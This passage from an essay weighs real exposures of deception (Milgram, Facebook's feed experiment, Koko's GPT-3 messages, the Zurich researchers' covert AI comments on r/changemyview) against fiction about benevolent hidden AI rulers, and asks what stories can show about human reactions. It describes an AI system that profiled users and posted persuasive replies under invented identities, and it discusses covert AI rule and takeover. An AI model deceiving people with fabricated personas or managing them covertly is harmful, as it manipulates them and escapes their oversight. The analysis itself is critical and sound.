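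This is still limited evidence about adults who uncover a secret. Everyone in the late group had found out by age 20, and the group included only 11 families. Seven of the 11 had used a donated egg, and mothers in egg donation families reported more family problems in any case. Families that already get on well may also find it easier to tell a child early. In the young adults' own questionnaires, those who learned later did worse on every measure, with a large gap in family relationships, but so few of them answered that the differences could be due to chance.

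The study does count against the idea that late exposure usually destroys a family. These mothers and children argued more, but they were still speaking. As a group, the 65 families were doing as well as the 52 families in the study that had conceived without help.

Research on adoption suggests the same conclusion. When the psychologist Amanda Baden and colleagues surveyed 254 adult adoptees in 2019, those who had learned of their adoption at 3 or older reported more distress and less satisfaction with life than those who had learned earlier. Golombok and colleagues also cite studies in which adoptive parents who communicated poorly about the adoption had worse relationships with their adolescent children.

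Hidden parentage lasts long enough and matters enough to resemble the fictional cases, but disclosure ends the deception almost at once. Unlike a fictional character, the child has no system of control left to destroy. The remaining option is to search for the donor, as the registry's members were doing. Some of that searching may be reactance, but curiosity explains it just as well.

### Volunteers who thought they had hurt someone

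Psychologists who deceive volunteers normally tell them the truth afterwards, in a conversation called a debriefing. The best-known case is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. Volunteers believed they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter told them to give another man a stronger electric shock each time he answered wrongly. The man was an accomplice and the shocks were fake, but many volunteers continued to the highest level.

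According to The Open University, Milgram's volunteers learned the experiment's true purpose afterwards and had a friendly meeting with the man they thought they had shocked. A year later, about 84 per cent told Milgram they were glad to have taken part, and 1.3 per cent said they were sorry.

Researchers later found many of the replies from Milgram's volunteers in the Yale archives. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* reports that 44 per cent were "very glad" to have taken part and that 64 per cent said the experiment had not bothered them at all. Macquarie University's *Psychologists say Milgram's famous experiment on obedience to authority has been misunderstood* describes feedback from 659 of about 800 volunteers, most of whom were very happy to have taken part. Alex Haslam, one of the psychologists who analysed the replies, thinks the main reason they were not distressed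 is that they did not believe they had done anything wrong.

Milgram helped shape that belief by sending the questionnaire with a report that explained the deception and why he thought it necessary. The volunteers could therefore read his defence just before they told him how they felt. In Dick's story, the Old Man also explains his plan for world peace before he hears what Ed thinks of it. However, Ed was afraid of what would happen to his mind, while Milgram's volunteers were free to complain.

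Russell (2024) notes in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* that the experimenter at least occasionally skipped the debriefing without Milgram's knowledge, citing the journalist Gina Perry, who listened to the recordings at Yale and interviewed former volunteers. Anyone who missed the debriefing went home believing that he had given a stranger dangerous shocks. Perry took up the subject after hearing that several people from a 1970s repetition of the experiment in Melbourne were still suffering decades later.

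Even if the figures are right, they don't show that people enjoy discovering a deception. For Milgram's volunteers, the exposure was good news because it meant they had not hurt anybody. People who uncover a hidden ruler usually learn something less comforting. A closer parallel to the volunteers would be a general who believes he has lost a city and then learns that the ruler staged the battle.

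Other deceived volunteers are fairly forgiving too. The psychologist Larry Christensen reviewed the research in 1988 and concluded that people in deceptive experiments generally did not mind the deception and reported enjoying the experience more than people in experiments without it. This seems to conflict with the coin game, where liars got low marks for moral character. But people can dislike a liar and still enjoy taking part in an experiment. The volunteers had also agreed to be in an experiment and could judge the institution and its purpose, whereas players in the coin game knew nothing about the stranger who misled them.

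Milgram deceived his participants for science, not for their own good, and they seem to have accepted science as a good enough reason. A hidden ruler might likewise do better by pointing to a cause its subjects share than by telling them it knew what they wanted. That excuse did little to help the liars in the coin game.

### Facebook and the sad posts

In June 2014 the Facebook researcher Adam Kramer and two academics published an experiment on nearly 700,000 of the site's users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had filtered these users' news feeds so that some saw fewer posts with happy words and others saw fewer with sad ones. Their own posts then shifted very slightly in the same direction. Facebook had not asked any of them, and relied on the general terms they had accepted when they joined.

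Kramer said the company wanted to know whether friends' cheerful posts made people feel left out and whether gloomy posts drove them away from the site. The first aim is at least partly kind and the second is commercial, but neither would have helped the people whose feeds became gloomier that week.

Users, journalists and academics objected loudly. A privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, and the journal that published the study added a note of concern about consent. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, apologized for how the company had communicated about the experiment. That October, Facebook announced stricter internal reviews of its research.

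Facebook's users mostly stayed. The company reported 1.32 billion monthly users in mid-2014 and 1.39 billion at the end of the year. Growth elsewhere could hide many angry departures, but there was no mass exit. Most of those who were angry also had no way of knowing whether Facebook had changed their own feed.

### Koko and the kind messages

Koko, an online service where people in distress exchange messages of support, comes closer to benevolent management. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that the service had used GPT-3, an AI language model, to help write messages to about 4,000 people. Human helpers could send the AI's draft, edit it or throw it away. Recipients rated these messages higher than messages written by humans alone, and replies arrived in about half the time.

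Morris added that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them. He thought simulated empathy felt empty, and Koko withdrew the feature. Critics on Twitter, some of them specialists in research ethics, accused him of experimenting on vulnerable people without their consent. Morris replied that users had been informed, because the messages carried a label saying a bot had collaborated on them.

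If Morris was right about the label, there was hardly any secret to expose. But his account suggests that exposure can spoil a benefit without provoking a rebellion. A message of sympathy is valuable partly because a person took the trouble to write it. People whose hunger had been ended would be just as well fed after learning who had arranged it, so a hidden ruler's material gifts might survive exposure better than any comfort it had given. However, Morris's remark is the only evidence that the ratings fell, and he published no figures on how sharply.

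### The strangers on r/changemyview

The Reddit forum r/changemyview invites people to post an opinion and hear arguments against it. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the forum has nearly 4 million members. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to join the arguments. The AI posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

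*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the system worked. Other language models guessed a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts, so that some of the replies could be tailored to them. The system wrote sixteen possible replies to each post, a language model picked the best, and an account posted it after a random delay. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 per cent claimed a personal identity or experience. The invented people included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

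The researchers claimed good intentions. In a statement included in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they argued that people on the forum had asked for opposing arguments, and said they had checked every comment for harm. Telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible. A university spokeswoman described the wider project as research into whether AI could reduce polarization in political debate (Ho, 2025). Any such benefit would have gone mainly to society later, and only incidentally to the people in the arguments.

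The researchers told the forum's volunteer moderators about the experiment on 17 March, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, whose ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to stop publication. The commission called the risks minimal and the insights important. The moderators made the experiment public on 26 April.

The public announcement achieved what the private complaint had not. It drew about 1,500 comments, some about trust. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, he said that Reddit had banned the accounts, was preparing formal legal demands and would get better at detecting fake users. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit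 users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the researchers decided not to publish, and that the university promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such projects. Reddit also let the moderators release the AI's comments, which allowed Jaidka and Ahmed to study them.

The moderators objected to the secrecy and the method, but not to research itself. One told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who ask first, and that they could not accept active manipulation of their members without permission. The surveyor who demands the truth for everyone and then votes to keep the manager has a similar attitude.

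Not everybody was angry. One commenter on Retraction Watch's article asked why it mattered who had written the words if they had changed someone's mind. Another, in a separate exchange, wrote that they were willing to change their mind online only because they believed they were talking to a person, and that they would become impossible to persuade if bots took over. Both have a point. A sound argument about tax is still sound if a machine wrote it, but an argument that relies on the writer having survived a rape fails if the writer invented the experience.

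### Anger without a revolution

All these cases differ from covert benevolent rule in ways that affect what people could do about them.

| Case | People affected | Meant to help them? | Duration | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden donor conception | The children of one family | Partly | Often decades | Breaking with the family |
| Milgram | About 800 | No, to help science | One session | Refusing to go on |
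| Facebook | Nearly 700,000 | Not directly | One week | Leaving the site |
| Koko | About 4,000 | Yes | A short trial | Leaving the service |
| r/changemyview | Users in some 1,500 discussions | Indirectly | Four months | Leaving the forum |
| Covert benevolent rule | A town or a world | Yes | Often generations | Often none |

People can be angry for years without doing anything. Those who complain ask the manager, or someone with power over the manager, to put things right. People can also revolt, either quietly by leaving, which is called exit, or more loudly by trying to bring down the management.

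Anger and complaint are easy to find in these cases, but exit is rarer, or at least harder to see. Fiona stopped speaking to her mother for a couple of weeks, and Facebook kept growing. The moderators and Reddit came closest to an open break when they tried to block publication and threatened legal action, but the experiment was already over, so they could only punish the people who ran it and discourage another attempt.

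Most of the people who took action had not been deceived themselves. They were mainly moderators, lawyers, regulators and academics, many of whom had never exchanged a word with a bot or lost a post from their feed. They had the standing and experience to object on other people's behalf. An exposed ruler might therefore face its first serious opposition from a town's councillors and lawyers, even if most residents were only mildly annoyed.

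The public cases probably make people look angrier than they are, because an exposure that upsets nobody doesn't become news. They also leave out every manager who kept the secret. In all three cases, the managers themselves disclosed what they had done. Facebook's researcher published a paper, Morris posted on Twitter, and the Zurich team wrote to the moderators. They evidently didn't expect the anger that followed, and a manager who did expect it would have had good reason to say nothing.

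People also had less at stake with Facebook than they would under a ruler that kept them safe and fed and chose their jobs and homes. Nobody had to give up peace or food to protest against Facebook, which made protesting easier, but there was also less to protest about. The first difference suggests that people would protest less against such a ruler, and the second suggests that they would protest more. These cases can't show which would matter more.

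Complaint worked as well as it did because the managers answered to other people or depended on them. The Zurich researchers answered to a university and depended on Reddit, and Facebook had to consider regulators and advertisers. A ruler of the whole world answers to nobody. Its subjects can petition it, but if it refuses, they must either put up with it or fight it. Writers may therefore leave out the complaint stage because their premise makes complaint useless, not because they misjudge people. Clarke did include it. His Freedom League starts with a petition, and the League's extremist wing turns to kidnapping only after Karellen has ignored the petition.

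## How much a fictional reaction can count as evidence

The petition in Clarke's *Childhood's End* seems more realistic than the shooting Graham added for television. A reader can tell this only by comparing the two versions with real cases, and a reader who has those cases hardly needs the novel as evidence.

### Films as false precedents

Yudkowsky named the fallacy of generalizing from fictional evidence in a 2003 talk. He had noticed that when he brought up advanced AI, people usually responded first by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thought they were treating the films as history, as if the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films had happened on another planet and might now happen here. He didn't think they took the films for prophecies, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date the films gave for the war.

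A story is poor evidence of how real people would react because its author has to pick one outcome, whereas a forecaster can give one outcome a 60 per cent chance and another 40, or admit to having no idea. Each detail the author then adds makes the scene more convincing but the whole story less probable.

Yudkowsky also objected to letting a film determine which possibilities people consider. Someone who asks whether people would smash the computer, like Spooner, or give thanks, like Ed Fletcher, is considering only two endings that writers happened to use. They will probably overlook the surveyor who demands the truth for everyone and then votes to keep the manager, because she appears in neither ending.

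Yudkowsky left room for fiction to count as some evidence. He once caught himself arguing about a character's injuries in a Vernor Vinge novel as though they were facts. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to portray the character that way, for reasons that might or might not include Vinge's best guess about the future. Likewise, Spooner's destruction of VIKI isn't evidence of how people treat computers, because it never happened. The filmmakers chose to have him destroy it, and a belief about human nature is one of several possible reasons for that choice.

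Fiction might also bias people who never cite it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom supposed that films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic. If so, people will overestimate the chance of any future that makes a good story, an error he called good-story bias. He thought humanity might be much more likely to go extinct suddenly, with nobody to take its place, than to win a heroic victory over robot warriors, but few people would enjoy a film about the extinction. He recommended putting more faith in boring hypotheses and less in dramatic ones.

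After a benevolent ruler is exposed, people might just complain for a month, a committee might publish a report, and the control room might open to visitors. Bostrom advises taking boring outcomes like this more seriously than feels natural. But he only supposed that we are biased toward dramatic outcomes and didn't measure the bias, so his argument shows which way to correct our estimates but not by how much. Dull outcomes also aren't likely just because they are dull. Real people sometimes do fairly dramatic things, as the Dutch organ donors did when they rushed to withdraw their consent.

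### What a novelist could know about it

Philosophers disagree about whether readers learn anything about people from fiction. Jerome Stolnitz argued in 1992 that they learn very little. He reasoned that scientists have methods and historians have documents, but nobody can describe a method for reaching artistic truth. He added that some people believe in a religion or in the findings of science, but nobody has heard of an artistic believer.

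Stolnitz tried to extract a truth from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, an example Vidmar (2019) discusses in *Literature and Truth*. With the novel's details included, the claim is that pride and prejudice kept two attractive people apart in Regency Hertfordshire, which only summarizes the plot. Without those details, it becomes the general claim that pride and prejudice keep attractive people apart, which a story about invented lovers can't prove. Stolnitz also complained that such statements are vague about how many people they cover.

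Williamson's "With Folded Hands" does badly on this test. Readers learn either that a salesman in Two Rivers gave in to the humanoids or, if the details are removed, that people resent too much protection. The second point is already common knowledge, and the story leaves open whether it applies to one person in a hundred or nearly everyone. Stolnitz also observed that people happily accept contradictions between works of art. *Astounding* printed Underhill's misery in 1947 and Calvin's delight in 1950, and no reader had to decide which was correct, whereas scientists at two laboratories with results that far apart would have had to find out why.

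Peter Lamarque and Stein Olsen value literature more highly, but for a different reason. Stroud's *Simulation, Subjective Knowledge, and the Cognitive Value of Literary Narrative* describes their view as being that literature matters because it gives readers lasting themes to "grapple with", whether or not it conveys truths. That suits "The Evitable Conflict", where Byerley finds the Machines' rule horrible, Calvin finds it wonderful, and the reader has to think about who is right. On this view, it would be a mistake to ask Asimov's story to show whether most people would side with Calvin, because it was never meant to do that.

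Gregory Currie doubts, in particular, that fiction teaches us about minds. A novel may leave readers feeling that its author understands people, but a persuasive author can create that feeling with false psychology, and novelists don't test their accounts. People seem to guess poorly how a surprising DNA test would affect them, which gives some reason to share his doubt.

Other philosophers defend fiction. *Fiction, Belief and Understanding* (Friend, 2023) lists the benefits they claim for it, including empathy, psychological insight and a better moral imagination. Martha Nussbaum thinks novels train attention, so readers get better at noticing what matters in a particular person's situation. This defence works quite well for stories of exposed rulers. A researcher who had read about Underhill's pretended happiness and Forester's manufactured happiness would know not to measure consent to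 a powerful ruler by asking people whether they were content. But reading Williamson would not show the researcher how often real people pretend to be happy or are made to feel happy.

Catherine Elgin compares a work of fiction to a thought experiment, in which the author strips away distractions so that one feature stands out. Clarke did something like this when he kept the same rulers and changed the secret. Readers can check each step of a thought experiment about physics against principles they already accept, but when the question is how people would feel, they can only ask whether the reaction seems plausible to them. A novelist also reports only one answer, whereas the students De Brigard asked split almost evenly over whether to leave the simulation.

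A third defence, from Vidmar, treats the novelist as a witness. Readers can judge whether an author is in a position to know, as they would with any other informant, and critics punish novels that get people wrong. She makes this case mainly for realistic writers, many of whom do a lot of research. Austen, for example, lived among the sort of people she described. Nobody in this dispute has lived under a secret world government, so Asimov and Clarke can't be witnesses to the exposure of one. They can still be witnesses to smaller matters, as Williamson was to overprotection.

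Fiction used as testimony also needs checking, and defenders of the view that we can learn from fiction could have done more to check it. Slugan, in *What Counts as (Evidence of) Narrow Aesthetic Cognitivism*, objects that they have mostly debated theory and neglected empirical studies. They argue that fiction can express truths but do not discuss what would justify those truths.

Some fiction writers may not have been predicting anything. In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) argues that fiction works through figures of speech, and that readers misread it when they take it literally. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a society destroys its machines for fear that they will evolve and take over. Butler later explained that he had been illustrating a false analogy. The mathematician Alan Turing nevertheless cited the book when he predicted that machines would eventually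 take control.

Williamson's humanoids may also stand for well-meant inventions that end badly. In that case Underhill's surrender expresses helplessness about technology, and it would be odd to ask what share of householders would do the same. Heffernan goes too far, though, when she dismisses the fear of intelligent machines because it comes from fiction, since a novel about an event can't prove either that it will happen or that it won't.

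### One ending, in numbers

How far a story should change someone's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the story's ending is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, using invented percentages, that films about exposed rulers end in revolt 80 per cent of the time if real people would revolt, and 70 per cent of the time if they would not, because studios want a fight either way. A viewer who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that people would revolt, and then sees one such film end in revolt, should raise that estimate to about 53 per cent.

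In a simple example, there are 100 worlds where people would revolt and 100 where they would not, and each world produces one film. A revolt occurs in 80 of the first group's films and 70 of the second's. A viewer who has seen a film with a revolt must be in one of those 150 worlds. People would really revolt in 80 of them, so the viewer's belief that people would revolt should rise from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 80 to 70, or about 1.14. A ratio of 1 would leave the belief unchanged.

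A film that ends in acceptance would change the viewer's belief more, because these studios make fewer of them. The first hundred worlds produce 20 such films and the second hundred produce 30, so the viewer's belief that people would revolt should fall from 50 per cent to 40.

With these numbers, many fictional revolts can even count as evidence against the idea that people revolt. If ten filmmakers worked independently and seven of them chose revolt, the viewer's belief that people would revolt should drop to about 43 per cent, because seven in ten is exactly the share to expect if people would not. To learn anything from a count of rebellious endings, the viewer has to know how many filmmakers would produce even if real people would not revolt.

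Nobody knows how often stories would show a given reaction if real people would react that way, or how often they would show it if real people wouldn't. Different versions of the same story suggest that the two percentages are fairly close. Human nature presumably didn't change much between Dick's "Adjustment Team" and Nolfi's film version, *The Adjustment Bureau*, but the ending did, so endings must depend heavily on other things.

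### Ten films from one template

If all ten independent filmmakers chose revolt, their ten ratios of 1.14 would multiply to about 3.8 and raise the viewer's belief from 50 per cent to 79. If instead the first filmmaker chose revolt and the other nine copied the film because it made money, the copies would end in revolt whatever real people are like. Each copy would therefore have a ratio of 1, and the viewer's belief should stay at the 53 per cent it reached after the first film.

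The 1960s American television series *Star Trek* provides a real example of copying. In "The Return of the Archons" (February 1967), the crew of the starship *Enterprise* visit a peaceful planet with an unseen ruler called Landru. Reactor's *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch The Return of the Archons* recounts how the science officer, Spock, works out that a computer runs this perfectly orderly society. He reminds Captain Kirk of the Prime Directive, which forbids them to interfere with other cultures. Kirk answers that the rule protects living cultures, not stagnant ones, and talks the computer into destroying itself. The m0vie blog's *Star Trek Return of the Archons Review* (2013) calls this the archetypal *Star Trek* plot and traces it to an earlier episode, "What Are Little Girls Made Of?"

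"The Apple" followed eight months later, with a different writer but the same director. In it, a machine called Vaal looks after a small tribe who bring it food, never age and have no children. When Vaal attacks the *Enterprise*, Kirk stops the villagers from feeding it and has the ship's weapons destroy it. Critics noticed the repetition. Reflections on Film and Television's *Star Trek 50th Anniversary Blogging* (2016) groups "The Apple" with "The Return of the Archons" and "A Taste of Armageddon" as stories in which Kirk interferes with a culture run by a computer. TrekToday keeps a tally of Kirk's contests with God, and counts three or four wins for Kirk and none for God.

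Counting these episodes as separate observations would mean counting one format several times. The series' captain had to solve a planet's problem within the hour, and the producers could reuse a solution that worked. Similarly, stories by writers who all hoped to sell to Campbell were not independent evidence about human nature.

The episodes are also weak evidence because Kirk, who ends the management, is a visitor who never benefited from it. A few locals secretly oppose Landru and help Kirk, but Vaal's villagers would have gone on feeding their machine if he had let them. A tally of fictional revolts would probably include "The Apple", although the managed people in it never rebel.

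### The stories nobody writes

Fictional exposures are not a fair sample, because they leave out many that no studio would film. Covert rule might most often go undiscovered, but a film about a benevolent manager needs the manager to slip up before the plot can start. Fiction therefore mostly describes managers who are careless or losing control, and people may well react worse to them than to a manager whose competence they had no reason to doubt.

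Writers choose whose reaction to follow, and they usually choose someone discontented. The contented neighbours appear mainly as people the hero has failed to convince. Suppose a hundred residents of one fictional town of ten thousand would revolt on learning the truth, and six thousand would in another town of the same size. Both towns have enough rebels for a novel, and the two novels could be identical. A story about one rebel can show that a revolt is conceivable, which few people doubted, but not how many residents would revolt.

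Finally, most of these stories end too early to show whether the rebels would come to miss their rulers. Kirk tells Vaal's people that they are better off growing up, having children and dying, and then he leaves. Vaal had controlled their weather, but viewers never see them face a bad harvest. *I, Robot* ends soon after VIKI's destruction, and *The Adjustment Bureau* ends with the lovers' future still undecided. Andrew Harlan, who sabotages Eternity and then tries to undo the damage, is a rare fictional rebel whose story continues long enough to show regret.

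Because these effects mostly exaggerate revolt, stories that end in acceptance can be more trustworthy, but only if the author had no separate reason for choosing that ending. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an author as keen as Asimov to defend robots would write acceptance 90 per cent of the time if real people would accept a benevolent ruler, and 85 per cent if they would not. One of this author's contented endings should raise a 50 per cent belief that people would accept such a ruler to only about 51 per cent. Mori's grateful soul in *Colorful* is similarly weak evidence, because Mori wanted to comfort unhappy readers.

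An ending deserves more weight if the author had reasons to avoid it. Clarke partly shared Wainwright's beliefs but still made the public indifferent to Wainwright. This is better evidence of what Clarke thought people were like than the same indifference would be if Wainwright were a fool with opinions Clarke despised. It is still only Clarke's opinion, and his plot needed a calm population.

Authors' comments outside their stories can be more useful evidence than the stories, because the comments don't have to supply a plot. When Graham told an interviewer that people mostly do as they're told, he wasn't trying to fill a second night of television.

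### Why audiences enjoy a revolt

Someone defending fiction as evidence could accept all this about authors and point to the audience instead. Writers try many endings, and the public decides which ones make money. If millions of people pay to watch somebody defy a hidden manager, their enjoyment is a fact about real people, even if the plot is contrived.

The best argument for treating these stories as psychological evidence is that they are popular, and it is partly right. Viewers could not enjoy a revolt whose motive made no sense to them. They readily understand a man who wants to choose his own wife, but a thriller about a man who risks his life to bring back smallpox would have trouble finding an audience. So the popularity of these films is evidence that people recognize the urge to resist being managed and sympathize with those who act on it.

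People are about equally likely to enjoy a film about a rebel whether or not they would revolt themselves. Born rebels would enjoy watching someone like them. People who comply all their lives and slightly resent it might enjoy the film even more, because the hero does what they never will. Similarly, the popularity of murder mysteries doesn't suggest that their readers are dangerous. If Le Guin was right that the oppressed have rarely rebelled, a public that seldom revolts can still insist on rebels in its fiction.

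Viewers also risk no more than the price of a ticket when they watch a revolt. Spooner's audience went home to the same food and safety as before. When people bet real money, they gave up only about a tenth of their expected winnings to stay in control. Ticket sales partly reflect how much people dislike murderous robots and like Matt Damon and Emily Blunt, because filmmakers don't rely on defiance alone to draw an audience.

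The audience's sympathy could also affect how well rebels do after a real exposure. A hundred rebels in a town of ten thousand might get nowhere if their neighbours thought them ungrateful vandals. They would do better if their neighbours had grown up cheering for rebels like them in stories, even if those neighbours never joined the rebellion.

### Whether stories change the reaction

If so, fiction might also help to cause the behaviour it seems to predict. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) tested whether stories about oppressive governments make people more willing to justify rebellion. Its three experiments involved 272 American adults in the first and about 700 students in the other two. In each, one randomly chosen group read about 1,700 words from the opening of *The Hunger Games*, a novel in which a government forces children to fight to the death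 on television. The group then watched nearly 18 minutes of clips from the films, in which the heroine inspires an uprising.

Everyone was then asked to rate how justified five illegal actions are "if a government is perceived as unjust", from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The table gives the average ratings of 550 people from the three experiments, some of whom had seen *The Hunger Games* and some nothing.

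| Action | After *The Hunger Games* | After nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 |
| Damaging property | 34 | 28 |
| Cyberattacks | 34 | 30 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 |

The story made people more tolerant of violence and raised their agreement that violence is sometimes necessary for justice by about 8 points. It did not change their view of peaceful disobedience. In the first experiment, a third group read and watched parts of *Divergent*, another series about a controlled society. The results were similar, so the effect did not depend on one heroine.

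Jones and Paris used the other two experiments to rule out simpler explanations. In the second, some students watched car crashes and fistfights from the *Fast & Furious* films. According to the researchers' account in Good Authority, these students became no more willing to justify political violence. In the third, some students read and watched news about the Thai protests of 2013 and 2014, including tear gas and gunfire, but this coverage of a real uprising had little effect on them. The researchers concluded that the dystopian narrative mattered, beyond the violence in it.

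The third experiment is weaker than this suggests. Students who saw *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest and armed rebellion about 5 points higher than students who saw nothing, but neither difference was statistically significant. The differences between the *Hunger Games* students and those who saw the Thai news were clearer. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which check for a change only in the expected direction and so make one easier to detect. But participants were probably not trying to please the researchers, since only 2 of 973 guessed the expected result.

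The experiments concern the wrong kind of ruler for this question. Alliance for Peacebuilding's *How does fiction shape politics* quotes the researchers' definition of the genre, in which an overwhelmingly powerful government "acts to undermine core values such as freedom and justice". The researchers' question also had people assume a government seen as unjust. Someone who discovers a kindly manager would first have to decide whether the management was unjust, and the experiments did not test whether stories affect that decision. A more relevant experiment would have one group read "The Evitable Conflict" and another read "With Folded Hands", then ask both about a manager who had done people good.

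The effect was also modest. Even after the clips, the average answer on armed rebellion was closer to "never" than to "always", and people answered soon after watching. In Good Authority, the researchers write that dystopian fiction alone is highly unlikely to send people out to break things, because mass violence also depends on grievances, resources and opportunity. They mention research in which science fiction about killer robots influenced the opinions of people who consume a lot of science fiction, but not those of the general public.

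People who already have a grievance sometimes borrow from fiction. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* cites a 2014 New York Times report on the detention of Thai protesters who had used the salute from *The Hunger Games*. The protesters took the gesture from the films, but they had their own reasons to protest.

If the residents of a managed town ever stormed the control room, their favourite films might be part of the reason. An observer could take the revolt as evidence that the films were accurate about people, when the films had encouraged it. If the same residents had grown up on stories about grateful townspeople, they might have behaved differently.
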